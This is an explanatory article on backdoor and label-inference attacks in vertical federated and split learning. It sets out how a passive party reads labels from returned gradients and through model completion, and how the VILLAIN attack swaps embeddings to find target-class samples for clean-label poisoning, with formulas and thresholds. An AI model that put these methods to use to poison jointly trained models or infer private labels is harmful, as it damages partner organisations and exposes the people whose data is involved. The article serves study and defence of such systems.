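# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on split and vertical learning: how label knowledge lets an attacker choose which samples to poison

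## How training is divided among parties, and what a backdoor is

Vertical federated learning lets several organisations train one model about the same people when each holds different information about them and none will share its raw data. Most versions that use neural networks rely on split learning, in which each organisation runs one piece of the network on its own premises and shares only the numbers passed between pieces. One participant usually holds the labels, the correct answers from which the model learns. A backdoor is a hidden pattern, planted during training, that makes the finished model give an answer the attacker chose. The attacker may well be one of the participants. Such an attacker has to add the pattern to training samples labelled with the chosen answer, which is difficult for a participant who cannot see any labels.

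### An insurer, a wearable maker and a health centre

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that wants to predict the risk of each new applicant. The company has labels for its existing customers but knows little about their health or habits. A maker of wearable devices has activity data on many of the same people, and a health centre has their medical records. Privacy law keeps the three from merging their files, so they train a model jointly.

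The insurer is the *active party*, which sets the task, holds the labels and makes the final prediction. The other two are *passive parties*, which contribute features (the recorded facts about each person) but no labels. Many papers call the active party the server or the host. An active party may have no features of its own, and the survey *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) treats this variant separately.

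In horizontal federated learning, the better-known kind, participants hold the same features about different people, such as two hospitals with separate patients. Unlike a passive party in vertical learning, a dishonest participant in horizontal learning receives the whole model and can relabel its own data.

Most real uses are in finance and advertising. Liu and colleagues report that WeBank, a Chinese bank, works with an invoice agency to build risk models for its business customers. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes banks that supplement their credit records with data from shopping platforms or phone companies, and advertisers that use data from social media platforms. In the advertising system in *VFed-SSD* (2022), the party that holds the labels also buys extra attributes from a partner.

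It is unclear how widely vertical federated learning is used. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the number of commercial projects had grown significantly. Wu, Qin and colleagues, who include a WeBank researcher, still called real-world deployment limited in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (2025). Both can be true if use grew quickly from a small base, but an attack paper that opens with a bank as its example may not be describing a common deployment.

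### One step of training

Before training starts, the parties agree on payment and network design, and agree to take part in both training and later use. They then find the people they have in common through private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that identifies the sample IDs they share. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) explains that this procedure can avoid exposing the IDs they don't share. After this step, a given record number refers to the same person for every party.

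Training repeats a short cycle, which Liu and colleagues set out for the general case:

1. The active party picks a small batch of sample IDs and sends the list to the passive parties.
2. Each party $k$ looks up its own features $x_k$ for those IDs and runs them through its *bottom model* $G_k$, a local network with parameters $\theta_k$. The output, $H_k = G_k(x_k;\theta_k)$, is the *embedding*: a list of numbers, typically some dozens or hundreds per sample, that the party sends in place of its raw data. Split-learning papers also call it "smashed data".
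3. The active party joins the embeddings end to end and feeds them to its *top model* $F$, which produces a prediction $\hat{y} = F(H_1,\dots,H_K)$. It compares the prediction with the true label $y$ by means of a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and adjusts the top model to reduce it.
4. For each party the active party also computes the gradient $\partial \ell / \partial H_k$, which measures how the loss would change if each number in that party's embedding moved slightly. It sends this gradient back, and the party uses the chain rule to work out how to adjust its own bottom model:

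$$\nabla_{\theta_k}\ell = \sum_{i} J_{k,i}^{\top}\, g_{k,i}$$

where $i$ runs over the samples in the batch, $g_{k,i}$ is the gradient that came back for sample $i$, and the matrix $J_{k,i}$ records how each number in that sample's embedding changes with each parameter of the bottom model.

The label $y$ enters the calculation at step 3 and never leaves the active party. But the gradient sent at step 4 depends on $y$, and it goes to a party that is not supposed to know the label. Several attacks start from this leak, which the next section explains.

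The active party can also add or average the embeddings instead of joining them, and in some systems the top model is a fixed formula with nothing to train. Other systems use decision trees instead of neural networks. The parties can also encrypt the embeddings and gradients, but this requires a lot of computation. Bai and colleagues leave attacks on these encrypted systems to future work. The attacks in the following sections mostly concern the plain neural-network version with a trainable top model.

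When training ends, each party still has only its own piece of the model, so every prediction needs all the parties. If a new customer applies for insurance, the insurer sends out the customer's ID, the wearable maker and the health centre return fresh embeddings, and the top model combines them. A passive party therefore supplies part of the input for every query for as long as the system runs, whereas someone who plants a backdoor in an ordinary image classifier must later find a way to put the trigger in front of the camera.

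### Who holds the labels

*Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) proposed several arrangements, including the vertical one, for hospitals that wanted to train a model together without exchanging patient records. The arrangements differ in which party holds the labels, and so in how much work an attacker has to do.

In plain (or "vanilla") split learning, a client such as a radiology centre runs the first layers of the network, up to a "cut layer", and a server runs the rest. The client has complete inputs, such as whole images, rather than only some of the features. The server needs the labels because it computes the loss. *Love or Hate?* (2023) lists this as a drawback, because the client has to share its labels even though it keeps the raw images.

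U-shaped split learning removes that requirement by having the client run both the first and last layers of the network. The server runs the middle layers and returns their output to the client. In the version that *Split Without a Leak* (2023) uses, the client then compares the final output with its own labels and starts the backward pass. The server does most of the computing but sees neither inputs nor labels. Vepakomma and colleagues recommend this form when the label is sensitive, such as a patient's disease status.

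For vertically divided data, Vepakomma and colleagues describe a radiology centre and a pathology laboratory that each run their own first layers on data from the same patients. A server joins the two outputs and runs the remaining layers. This is the same protocol as the insurer's, and papers use "vertical split learning" and "vertical federated learning with model splitting" to mean much the same thing. Only the server has the labels.

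Plain and U-shaped split learning can also include many clients that hold the same kinds of features about different people. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) calls this horizontal split learning.

A client in the U-shaped form can easily plant a backdoor because it can change a sample's label to the one it wants, as Khan and Michalas (2025) note in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*. Authors define the plain form differently. If the client sends the labels to the server, it knows them and could send false ones. But Khan and Michalas describe plain split learning as a system in which the client holds the features and the server holds the labels, so a dishonest client has to infer the labels first. They also classify VILLAIN, the attack by Bai and colleagues on the vertical arrangement, as an attack on the plain form. The name of the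 arrangement therefore doesn't reliably indicate how difficult an attack is, and a reader has to check which party held the labels at the start.

### What a backdoor is

A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives one particular wrong answer, the *target label*, when the input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*. The *target class* is the set of samples that truly have the target label.

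Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, write the attacker's aim as a sum of two losses over the training data:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x;\theta),\, y\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+T;\theta),\, y_t\big)$$

$F$ is the whole model, $T$ is the trigger and $y_t$ is the target label. The left-hand term is ordinary learning, which trains the model to give the right answer on a clean sample. The right-hand term is the backdoor, which trains it to give the target label when the trigger is added to the same sample. An attacker who runs the training can write both terms into the code, but a passive party cannot, because the active party alone defines the loss. The passive party has to produce the effect of the right-hand term indirectly, by choosing what to send while the active party minimises what it believes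 is the left-hand term.

The trigger can be very simple. Xuan and colleagues use a white four-by-four-pixel square in the middle of a small photograph, or a fixed marker word in the middle of a film review. These are *input-space triggers*, which the attacker adds to its raw features before the bottom model processes them. An *embedding-space trigger* is a pattern of numbers that the attacker adds directly to the embedding, so its values don't have to be valid pixels or plausible medical readings.

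The damage a backdoor does depends on the task. The wearable maker in the insurance example could get an ineligible applicant approved. Xuan and colleagues imagine a loan model that rates anyone whose data contains the trigger as low risk. *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) tests its attack partly on advertising data, where false estimates of how often people click could lead a company to make bad buying decisions.

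Backdoor attacks that poison training data are either *dirty-label* or *clean-label*. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to samples of any class and changes their labels to the target label. For example, a picture of a dog with a white square added is labelled as an aeroplane. Nothing about the dog suggests an aeroplane, so the square is the only feature that explains the label. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels unchanged and adds the trigger only to samples that already belong to the target class, in this case pictures of real aeroplanes. The attacker hopes the model will learn to rely on the square even though the aeroplane is also visible.

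Clean-label attacks are the harder kind, but they are a passive party's only option because it cannot change the labels. Bai and colleagues conclude that placing a trigger on samples outside the target class is useless to such an attacker, so the attacker must find out which samples belong to that class.

### What a passive party can see and alter

A passive party has its own features for every aligned sample and knows which sample IDs are in each batch. It can inspect its own bottom model, and it receives the gradient for each embedding it sends.

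The attacker also has wide freedom in what it sends, because nothing in the protocol forces an embedding to come from the right person's data, or from any data. It can choose which samples to poison and in which rounds of training. It can also train its bottom model faster than agreed so that the top model comes to rely on its contribution. Bai and colleagues note that the server would find this difficult to check.

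A passive party has no access to the labels, the loss function or the top model, or to the other parties' features, embeddings and bottom models. The active party decides the embedding length and which samples go into each batch.

Whether the passive party ever sees a prediction is less settled. Bai and colleagues say that the server may withhold the results or may return predicted labels to users once the model is in service. If it returns them, an attacker can test whether its backdoor works.

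The other is how much the passive party knows about the task. Nearly all the attacks in the next sections assume it knows something. Bai and colleagues and Xuan and colleagues assume one sample that the attacker knows to be in the target class, and Naseri and colleagues assume a small labelled dataset. Zhao and colleagues object that the active party has no duty to reveal the task, the number of classes or what the classes mean. That seems too strict for some partnerships. An online shop that supplies repayment histories to a bank can guess that the model is about credit, even if it doesn't know which customers defaulted.

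Experiments usually also give the attacker a large share of the input. All three attack papers default to two parties, each with half of the features; for pictures, one party normally gets the left half and the other the right. Xuan and colleagues justify this choice by saying that most real systems have two parties. The setting still favours the attacker, who would control only about 6 per cent of what the top model receives if there were sixteen equal parties.

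### Measuring an attack

*Main-task accuracy* is the model's accuracy on clean test samples, and a good attack leaves it almost unchanged. Some papers call it clean data accuracy or test accuracy rate. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered test samples that the model assigns to the target label.

Zhao and colleagues define both differently, which affects how their results compare with older ones. For main-task accuracy they use macro-F1. The F1 for a class combines the fraction of the model's assignments to that class that are correct with the fraction of the class's samples that the model identifies. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose 90 per cent of applicants are low-risk and a model labels every applicant low-risk. Its ordinary accuracy is 90 per cent, but its macro-F1 is about 47 per cent.

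They also compute the attack success rate separately for the test samples of each true class and then average the results. As written, their formula includes samples that already belonged to the target class. Because a model assigns each sample to exactly one class, a trigger that has no effect will still score $1/C$ on average over all possible targets, where $C$ is the number of classes. That is 10 per cent with ten classes and 50 per cent with two.

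The *poison rate* is the share of samples that carry the trigger during training. Papers also call it the injection rate or the poisoning budget, and they differ in which samples they count in the total.

- Xuan and colleagues divide the number of poisoned samples by the number of all training samples. Their 1 per cent, on the 50,000 training images of the standard CIFAR-10 collection, comes to 500 images.
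- Bai and colleagues also use 1 per cent as their default, but they divide poisoned embeddings by all the embeddings that the attacker submits. A party submits an embedding for every sample in every pass through the data. Read literally, then, an attacker who starts poisoning halfway through training has half the rate of one who poisons the same samples from the start.
- Naseri and colleagues take their percentage from the target class alone. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so a budget of 10 per cent on their scale is again about 500 images.

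The poison rate can also be low when the attacker has poisoned every sample it can. A clean-label attacker can only poison samples from the target class, so its poison rate over all training samples cannot exceed that class's share of the data. If fraud makes up 1 per cent of a bank's training records and the attacker wants the model to flag honest customers as fraudsters, it could put the trigger on every fraud case and the poison rate would still be 1 per cent.

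## Why the trigger must sit on target-class samples, and how gradients reveal labels

A passive party cannot change labels, so its main decision is which samples to add the trigger to. A short calculation shows how much this choice affects the attack.

### What accurate selection is worth

Suppose a share $r$ of all training samples belongs to the target class, and a share $q$ of the triggered samples does. If the attacker puts the trigger on every sample it selects, $q$ is its selection precision. Now imagine a model that can see the trigger and nothing else. It should put the chance of the target label at $r$ for a random sample and at $q$ for a triggered one. On the scale of log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where independent pieces of evidence add up, the trigger contributes

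$$\Delta = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

By Bayes' rule, $e^{\Delta}$ is also the number of times more often the trigger appears on target samples than on other samples.

With ten equal classes, $r = 0.1$. The last column below shows the result of adding the trigger's log-odds to those of a test sample whose ordinary features give the target label a 1 per cent chance.

| Selection precision $q$ | Log-odds gained | Chance of the target label |
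|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 2.20 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 5.14 | 63% |

If an attacker poisons samples at random, then $q = r$, and the model learns nothing about the target from the trigger. Raising the poison rate doesn't help, because it only adds evidence that the trigger is irrelevant.

The same precision produces a larger gain when the target class is rarer. If fraud makes up 1 per cent of the records and half of the triggered records are fraud, the gain is 4.60. With two equally common classes, the gain at 50 per cent precision is zero.

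The classes of the wrong samples also matter. If half of the triggered samples are cats and the other half are all dogs, the model cannot use the trigger to choose between cats and dogs. If the wrong half is spread evenly over the nine other classes, the trigger favours cats over each of them by 2.20 in log-odds.

### Why the right samples may not be enough

The formula describes what an ideal learner would conclude. With perfect selection, $\Delta$ is infinite because no sample outside the target class carries the trigger. But a neural network learns in small steps, and the size of each step depends on the model's current error.

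A classifier gives each class $k$ a score $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\ln p_c$, where $c$ is the true class. The derivative of this loss with respect to $z_c$ is $p_c - 1$, so training pushes $z_c$ up with strength $1 - p_c$. For an aeroplane image carrying the trigger, the strength is 0.9 when the model gives the aeroplane class a probability of 0.1, which is ninety times the strength of 0.01 when that probability is 0.99.

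Early in training, every image is hard to classify, so the model can start to learn the trigger. But if the attacker has put the trigger on 500 of 5,000 aeroplane images, about ten times as many images reinforce the features that most aeroplanes share. Once those features are enough to classify the images, learning the trigger does little to reduce the loss.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed this on ordinary image models, trained by one party on whole images. They limited a standard attack to images already in the target class. Even with the trigger on 25 per cent of the class, or 1,250 images, the attack success rate passed 50 per cent for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, whereas about 75 images were enough with false labels.

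To fix this, Turner and colleagues made the poisoned images harder to classify. They altered each image in the way that most increased the loss of a separately trained model, but slightly enough that a person would still see the right object. With 75 such images, the attack's success rate passed 50 per cent on half of the classes. They also tracked the loss on 300 poisoned pictures of cars during training. The loss was low with the trigger present but stayed high without it, so the model was relying heavily on the trigger to classify them.

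Adding a little random noise to make images harder to classify strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. Turner and colleagues suggest that a model trained on nearly featureless images learns to use the trigger only when an image has no other useful features. That would not be enough for a backdoor, which has to work even on images that clearly belong to another class.

An attacker can also look for samples that are already hard for a model to classify. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports that attack software picks target-class samples at random by default, and found room for improvement in clean-label attacks on text. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) lists three measures of difficulty from earlier work: a sample's loss, the size of its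 gradient, and how often the model forgets it during training. All three normally require training a substitute model on every class.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, avoided that by using only images from the target class. They ran each image through a publicly available pretrained network, measured its average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours in the class, and poisoned the outliers. With a simple patch on 5 per cent of a CIFAR-10 class, or 250 images, the success rate rose from 31 per cent for random choice to 86 per cent. On German traffic signs it rose only from 6 to 10 per cent, so choosing outliers doesn't make every trigger effective.

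A passive party would struggle to copy these methods. The unusual members of the target class make the best poison, but the party is also most likely to misidentify them when it infers classes from its own features. Choosing the most typical members raises $q$ but selects samples that are easy for the model. The attacker also cannot alter the other parties' features, which still indicate the true class. Xuan and colleagues found the same competition in vertical learning. On CIFAR-10, their trigger succeeded 46 per cent of the time on unaltered samples, compared with 95 per cent when the attacker first replaced its own features with those of other samples.

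### What the returned gradient contains

Before any of this, the attacker has to find target-class samples, and the gradient that it receives for each embedding can help. The simplest case is a top model with one linear layer. Let $h$ be the attacker's embedding and $W_k$ the weights that connect it to the score of class $k$. The other parties' embeddings contribute an amount $b_k$ that doesn't depend on $h$:

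$$z_k = W_k \cdot h + b_k$$

For softmax and cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is $p_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The chain rule then gives the gradient that the attacker receives:

$$g = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,W_k$$

Separating out the true class $c$ makes the leak easier to see:

$$g = -(1-p_c)\,W_c + \sum_{k \neq c} p_k W_k$$

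The true class is the only one with a negative coefficient. The probabilities of the other classes add up to $1 - p_c$, so the whole gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident in the true class.

Xuan and colleagues use the same linear example but give the gradient as $W_c$, which would mean that every sample of a class returns an identical gradient throughout training. The full gradient has a minus sign in front of $W_c$, includes contributions from the other classes, and varies in size with the prediction. Their conclusion that samples of the same class return similar gradients is still a good approximation early in training.

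A three-class example shows why. Suppose the attacker's embedding has two numbers and the weights are $W_A = (1, 0)$, $W_B = (0, 1)$ and $W_C = (-1, -1)$. The weights stay fixed here for simplicity, although a real top model's weights change during training.

| Sample | Stage | True class | Probabilities of A, B, C | Gradient received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | early | A | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | (−0.90, 0.00) |
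| 2 | early | A | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | (−1.00, 0.10) |
| 3 | early | B | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | (0.10, −1.00) |
| 4 | late | A | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | (−0.02, 0.02) |
| 5 | late | A | 0.98, 0.00, 0.02 | (−0.04, −0.02) |

Attackers usually compare gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The gradients of samples 1 and 2, both from class A, have a similarity of 0.995. Samples 1 and 3 get the same prediction but have different labels, and their gradients have a similarity of −0.10. An attacker who knows sample 1 is in the target class could correctly accept sample 2 as a member of that class and reject sample 3.

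Late in training the gradients are roughly 20 to 35 times shorter, so any noise the active party adds has a larger effect. Their directions also vary more. Samples 4 and 5 are both from class A, but the similarity between their gradients is only 0.32, because the model's remaining probability falls mainly on class B for one sample and on class C for the other.

Hidden layers in the top model make labels even harder to infer from gradients, because they transform the gradient differently for each sample as it passes back. Xuan and colleagues found that adding hidden layers weakened their attack on the photograph datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which they attribute to wrongly inferred labels. They saw no significant difference on breast tissue images and film reviews, which each have only two classes.

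### Reading labels directly from gradients

The gradients reveal every label when the active party has no trainable top model and only adds up the class scores that the parties send. The attacker then receives the gradient $p_k - y_k$ for each class, and only the true class has a negative value. In *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recovered every training label this way on all six of their datasets, including one with 100 classes.

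With a trainable top model and two classes, the formula becomes

$$g = (p - y)(W_1 - W_0)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1 and $y$ is the label, 0 or 1. This gives the attacker two things to look at.

The size of the gradient helps reveal a record's label if one class is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of records are fraud and the model starts by giving every record a 1 per cent chance of fraud. A fraud record then returns a gradient scaled by 0.99 and a legitimate record returns one scaled by 0.01, so the largest gradients come from fraud records. If the two classes are equally common, both factors start near 0.5 and gradient size doesn't distinguish them.

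The gradient's direction reveals the label in both cases, because $p - y$ is negative for class 1 and positive for class 0. Under a linear top model, the two classes' gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and an attacker who knows one sample's label can tell which direction belongs to which class. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lists published attacks based on the gradient's norm and on its direction, called norm scoring and direction scoring. Both work only for two classes and need a separate gradient for each sample.

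Encryption can hide those separate gradients, so that a passive party sees only the average update to its own bottom model over a batch. Liu, Zou and colleagues showed that the passive party can still recover labels when the parties' scores are added together. It knows its own inputs to its last layer, so the average update gives it a set of linear equations in the unknown per-sample gradients. If the batch is no larger than the number of independent equations per class, there is only one solution, and the signs of the gradients reveal the labels.

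For larger batches, the attacker guesses the labels and the other party's outputs, computes the update those guesses would produce, and adjusts the guesses until that update matches the real one. On CIFAR-10, this method recovered 97.7 per cent of labels with batches of 128 samples and 89.3 per cent with batches of 2,048.

### Training a classifier on the attacker's own embeddings

Attackers can also infer labels using the bottom model. Training adjusts it to produce embeddings that help predict the label, so samples of the same class tend to have similar embeddings. In what Fu and colleagues call model completion, the attacker takes its trained bottom model, adds a few layers that output a label, and trains the result on a handful of labelled samples. It also trains on its unlabelled samples, using the model's predictions as their labels.

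Fu and colleagues gave the attacker half of each CIFAR-10 image. The comparison column shows the same procedure with a bottom model that had not been jointly trained.

| Labelled samples | Training labels inferred correctly | Without the jointly trained bottom model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.5% | 11.6% |
| 40 | 80.2% | 17.0% |
| 320 | 85.4% | 32.9% |

Most of the information therefore came from joint training, not from the labelled samples. With 40 labels, the result on test images was only 63 per cent, but a backdoor attacker needs the training labels.

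If the errors are spread evenly over the ten classes, 80 per cent accuracy also means about 80 per cent selection precision, and the formula for $\Delta$ gives the trigger a gain of 3.58. With ten labelled samples, the gain is 2.84. Both are well above zero, but the trigger still has to compete with ordinary features.

In a more active version, the attacker also speeds up its bottom model's learning. The attacker's optimiser enlarges each parameter's updates while they keep the same direction and shrinks them when the direction flips, to prevent overshooting. Accuracy with 40 labels rose to 84.8 per cent, while the joint model's accuracy on its main task fell by 1.4 points.

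Both versions work less well when the attacker holds a smaller share of the data. On a dataset of advertising clicks, an attacker with 12.5 per cent of the features could barely infer labels with the passive method, though the active method reached about 60 per cent. On the breast tissue images, the active attack's F1 score stayed above 0.70 with up to eight participants and fell to about 0.60 with ten.

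Xuan and colleagues object that model completion works only after training has finished, which is too late to poison the same training run. An attacker could try it on a partly trained bottom model, but that model's embeddings would probably separate the classes less well.

### How much the bottom model really knows

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, argue that these attacks succeed for a different reason. In their view, the bottom model mostly learns the structure of the features, while the top model learns to match features to labels. Inference then works because the natural groups in the data happen to coincide with the labels. For example, pictures of the digit 7 look alike, so they form a group even without labels.

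They first measured the mutual information between each layer's output and the labels, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Across five image datasets, the highest value in the top model was 13 to 307 times the highest in the bottom models. Each party's embedding contained less label information as the number of passive parties increased.

They also offer a proof that information about the label must increase with depth, but it wrongly assumes that the last layer produces the label. That layer produces the model's prediction, while the true label exists before training, and a layer cannot contain more information about the true label than the layers from which it is computed. Deeper layers can make that information easier to extract, which may explain the measurements.

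Liu, Xu and colleagues then changed the task so that labels no longer matched the natural groups. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one new task was to tell odd digits from even ones. On CIFAR-10, they merged the ten classes into five, for example by combining cats with dogs. They report that accuracy dropped sharply for model completion and for an attack that clusters embeddings.

Much of that drop comes from their scale. To allow for easier guessing with fewer classes, they divide accuracy on a new task by its chance level and multiply by the original task's chance level. A perfect attack on a two-class task therefore scores only 20 per cent. Undoing the conversion gives a different picture:

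| New task | Attack | Accuracy on original task | Rescaled accuracy on new task | Plain accuracy on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | model completion | 93.9% | 18.7% | 93.3% |
| MNIST, odd or even | clustering | 85.5% | 17.0% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, five groups | model completion | 29.6% | 23.5% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10, five groups | clustering | 18.7% | 17.3% | 34.6% |

On MNIST, the attacks inferred whether a digit was odd or even about as accurately as they had inferred the digit itself. But some attacks failed. For example, clustering fell from 20.5 per cent to about chance on photographs of house numbers.

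Their low accuracies on the original tasks are stronger evidence. Model completion reached only 30 per cent on CIFAR-10 even though the attacker held the whole image, while Fu and colleagues reached 80 per cent with half an image. The two experiments used different networks, and where the network is split between bottom and top models has a large effect. When Liu, Xu and colleagues moved three layers from the bottom model to the top, clustering accuracy on house numbers fell from 73 to 20.5 per cent. Fu and colleagues likewise report, in slides on their attack, that a deeper bottom model makes the active version more accurate.

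Liu, Xu and colleagues also tested an attack that sorts samples by their gradients. Even on MNIST with two parties, its accuracy was very low and sometimes below chance. Their top model had several layers, so the result doesn't contradict the linear example, but it shows that the linear example is a favourable case.

### Inferring labels with no labelled samples

*LEA*, the Label Enumeration Attack (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), uses the same natural groups. The attacker knows the number of classes but has no labelled samples. It first sorts its own data into that many clusters, and must then work out which label belongs to each cluster.

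To find the correct label assignment, the attacker tests each possible one. It copies its bottom model, adds its own top layer, trains for one round on the assumed labels and records the gradient. It keeps the assignment whose gradient is most similar to the real one from joint training. On breast cancer records with a neural network, the cosine similarity to the real gradient was 0.87 for the correct assignment and −0.70 for the wrong one.

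Ten classes allow 3,628,800 assignments of labels to clusters. Jiang and colleagues settle two clusters at a time, which needs only 190 models. This took 82 minutes on MNIST, and they estimate that the full search would take about three years.

With a trainable top model, the attack inferred 82.8 per cent of MNIST labels when the attacker held 18 of the 28 rows of each image. On the breast cancer records, it inferred 91 to 97 per cent. The paper reports a 50 to 90 per cent improvement over the best earlier attacks, but its comparison ran the model completion attack without the labelled samples that attack needs, which reduced it to guessing.

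The accuracy on credit records is up to 94 per cent, but giving every record the more common label would be about 91 per cent accurate, because that label is about ten times as common as the other. An attacker targeting the rare class needs to know what fraction of the samples it selects belong to that class, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

The attack also needs the real top model and the attacker's imitation to start with weights of the same sign, all positive in the experiments. Common initialization methods use both signs. With several classes, even matching signs shouldn't be enough. In the formula for $g$, swapping both the labels and the weights of two classes leaves the gradient unchanged, so an attacker that doesn't know the weights can't tell which assignment is real. So the assumption Jiang and colleagues state doesn't explain their result on ten digits.

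For a backdoor, however, an attacker that knew one sample from the target class could skip the enumeration and poison the cluster containing that sample. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that targeted backdoors may also be harder to plant if label inference is weaker than researchers thought, but their accuracy figures cover every sample, and a backdoor attacker needs to label only some. To poison 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, it needs 500 of the 5,000 target-class images and can choose those it is most confident about. Its precision on those 500 could be much higher than its overall accuracy, though they would also tend to be typical images, which are the hardest to use for teaching a model the trigger.

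## VILLAIN: finding target samples from one known example

VILLAIN, the attack by Bai and colleagues, starts from one known target-class sample, such as an aeroplane image. To test whether other samples belong to the same class, the attacker sends the server a false embedding for each one and compares the gradients the server returns. The attacker then adds a trigger to the embeddings of the samples identified as target-class.

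### Swapping one embedding for another

Let $e_t$ be the embedding of the known target sample and $e_i$ the embedding of a sample $i$ whose label the attacker wants to learn. When sample $i$ comes up in a batch, the attacker sends $e_i$ as usual and stores the returned gradient $g_i$. The next time sample $i$ comes up, normally one pass through the data later, the attacker sends $e_t$ in its place and receives a new gradient $\hat{g}_i$. It accepts the sample as a member of the target class if

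$$\frac{\lVert \hat{g}_i \rVert_2}{\lVert g_i \rVert_2} \le \theta \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert g_i \rVert_2 \le \mu$$

where the double bars mean the length of a vector and $\theta$ and $\mu$ are thresholds that the attacker sets.

The test works because only the attacker's part of the input changes, while the server keeps using sample $i$'s true label and the other parties' real embeddings. If sample $i$ is an aeroplane, both halves of the top model's input still look like an aeroplane, so its prediction barely changes. If sample $i$ is a dog, the attacker's half now looks like an aeroplane while the other half and the label still match a dog, so the loss and the gradient increase.

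With two classes and a linear top model, the length of the returned gradient depends only on the model's error, $|p-y|$. Suppose two parties each hold half of an image, and each half normally moves the log-odds by 3 towards the correct class.

| Sample | Embedding the attacker sends | Log-odds of aeroplane | Error | Growth of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | its own | 6 | 0.0025 | |
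| Aeroplane | the known aeroplane's | 6 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| Dog | its own | −6 | 0.0025 | |
| Dog | the known aeroplane's | 0 | 0.5 | about 200 |

Before the swap, the gradients for the aeroplane and the dog have the same length, so size alone wouldn't separate the two samples, but the swap does. *VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) reimplemented the attack and set $\theta$ to 10, which is well between the two results in the example.

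The condition on $\mu$ excludes samples on which the model already has a large error. Suppose the attacker holds the left half of a dog image, and that half happens to look like an aeroplane. The two halves cancel out both before and after the swap, so the error is 0.5 each time and the ratio is 1. The dog would pass the ratio test, but it fails the condition on $\mu$ because its first gradient is large. Bai and colleagues set $\mu$ from the average gradient length.

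A small first gradient shows that the model is confident in the sample's true label, whichever that is, as the ordinary dog in the table illustrates. VILLAIN explains this condition slightly differently, taking a small first gradient to show that the model confidently predicts the target label. The condition is better understood as a filter that removes samples on which the ratio is uninformative.

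The filter also removes hard-to-classify aeroplanes, which are the most useful ones to poison. The remaining samples are accurately chosen but mostly easy to classify, so VILLAIN needs a trigger strong enough to compensate.

Swapping is also unreliable at the start of training. If each half moves the log-odds by only 0.5, replacing a dog's embedding with an aeroplane's less than doubles the gradient. Bai and colleagues therefore wait several epochs (full passes through the data) before they begin swapping. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found that grouping gradients by class is informative only early in training.

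The gradient's direction carries information about the label, at least when there are only two classes. Bai and colleagues ignore direction, arguing that only the gradient's size is informative. But in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) scored each sample in advertising data by how closely its gradient pointed the same way as that of one known positive example. They measured how often a random positive example scored above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Direction scored 1 at all the training steps they plotted, and size scored above 0.9. An attacker that knows one sample and faces two classes may therefore not need to send false embeddings.

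Swapping should have a larger advantage when there are many classes or the top model is deep, because directions are harder to interpret in those cases. When Bai and colleagues deepened the top model from three layers to seven, selection precision on CIFAR-10 stayed between 96 and 99 per cent. The test only requires that a mismatched embedding increases the loss and that the increase reaches the attacker, and extra layers don't usually prevent either.

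### Choosing which samples to test

Every swap on a sample outside the target class gives the server a bad training example, such as an aeroplane's embedding with the label "dog". These examples train the top model to rely less on the attacker's embeddings. If the attacker tested CIFAR-10 images at random, nine tests in ten would have this effect.

To avoid most of them, the attacker trains a classifier $H$ that takes one of the attacker's embeddings and estimates whether the sample belongs to the target class. Bai and colleagues adapted $H$ from the model completion method of Fu and colleagues, which uses labelled examples of every class. $H$ needs much less information because it only has to separate the target class from everything else, and the results of earlier swaps provide the labels. The training is semi-supervised, so $H$ also learns from samples that the attacker hasn't tested.

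The attacker ranks the samples in each batch by their scores from $H$, swaps the embeddings of the top $n$, and uses the results to improve $H$. On CIFAR-10, $n$ is 14 in a batch of 128, which contains about 13 target-class images on average. A good classifier would therefore let the attacker test most of the target images and few others.

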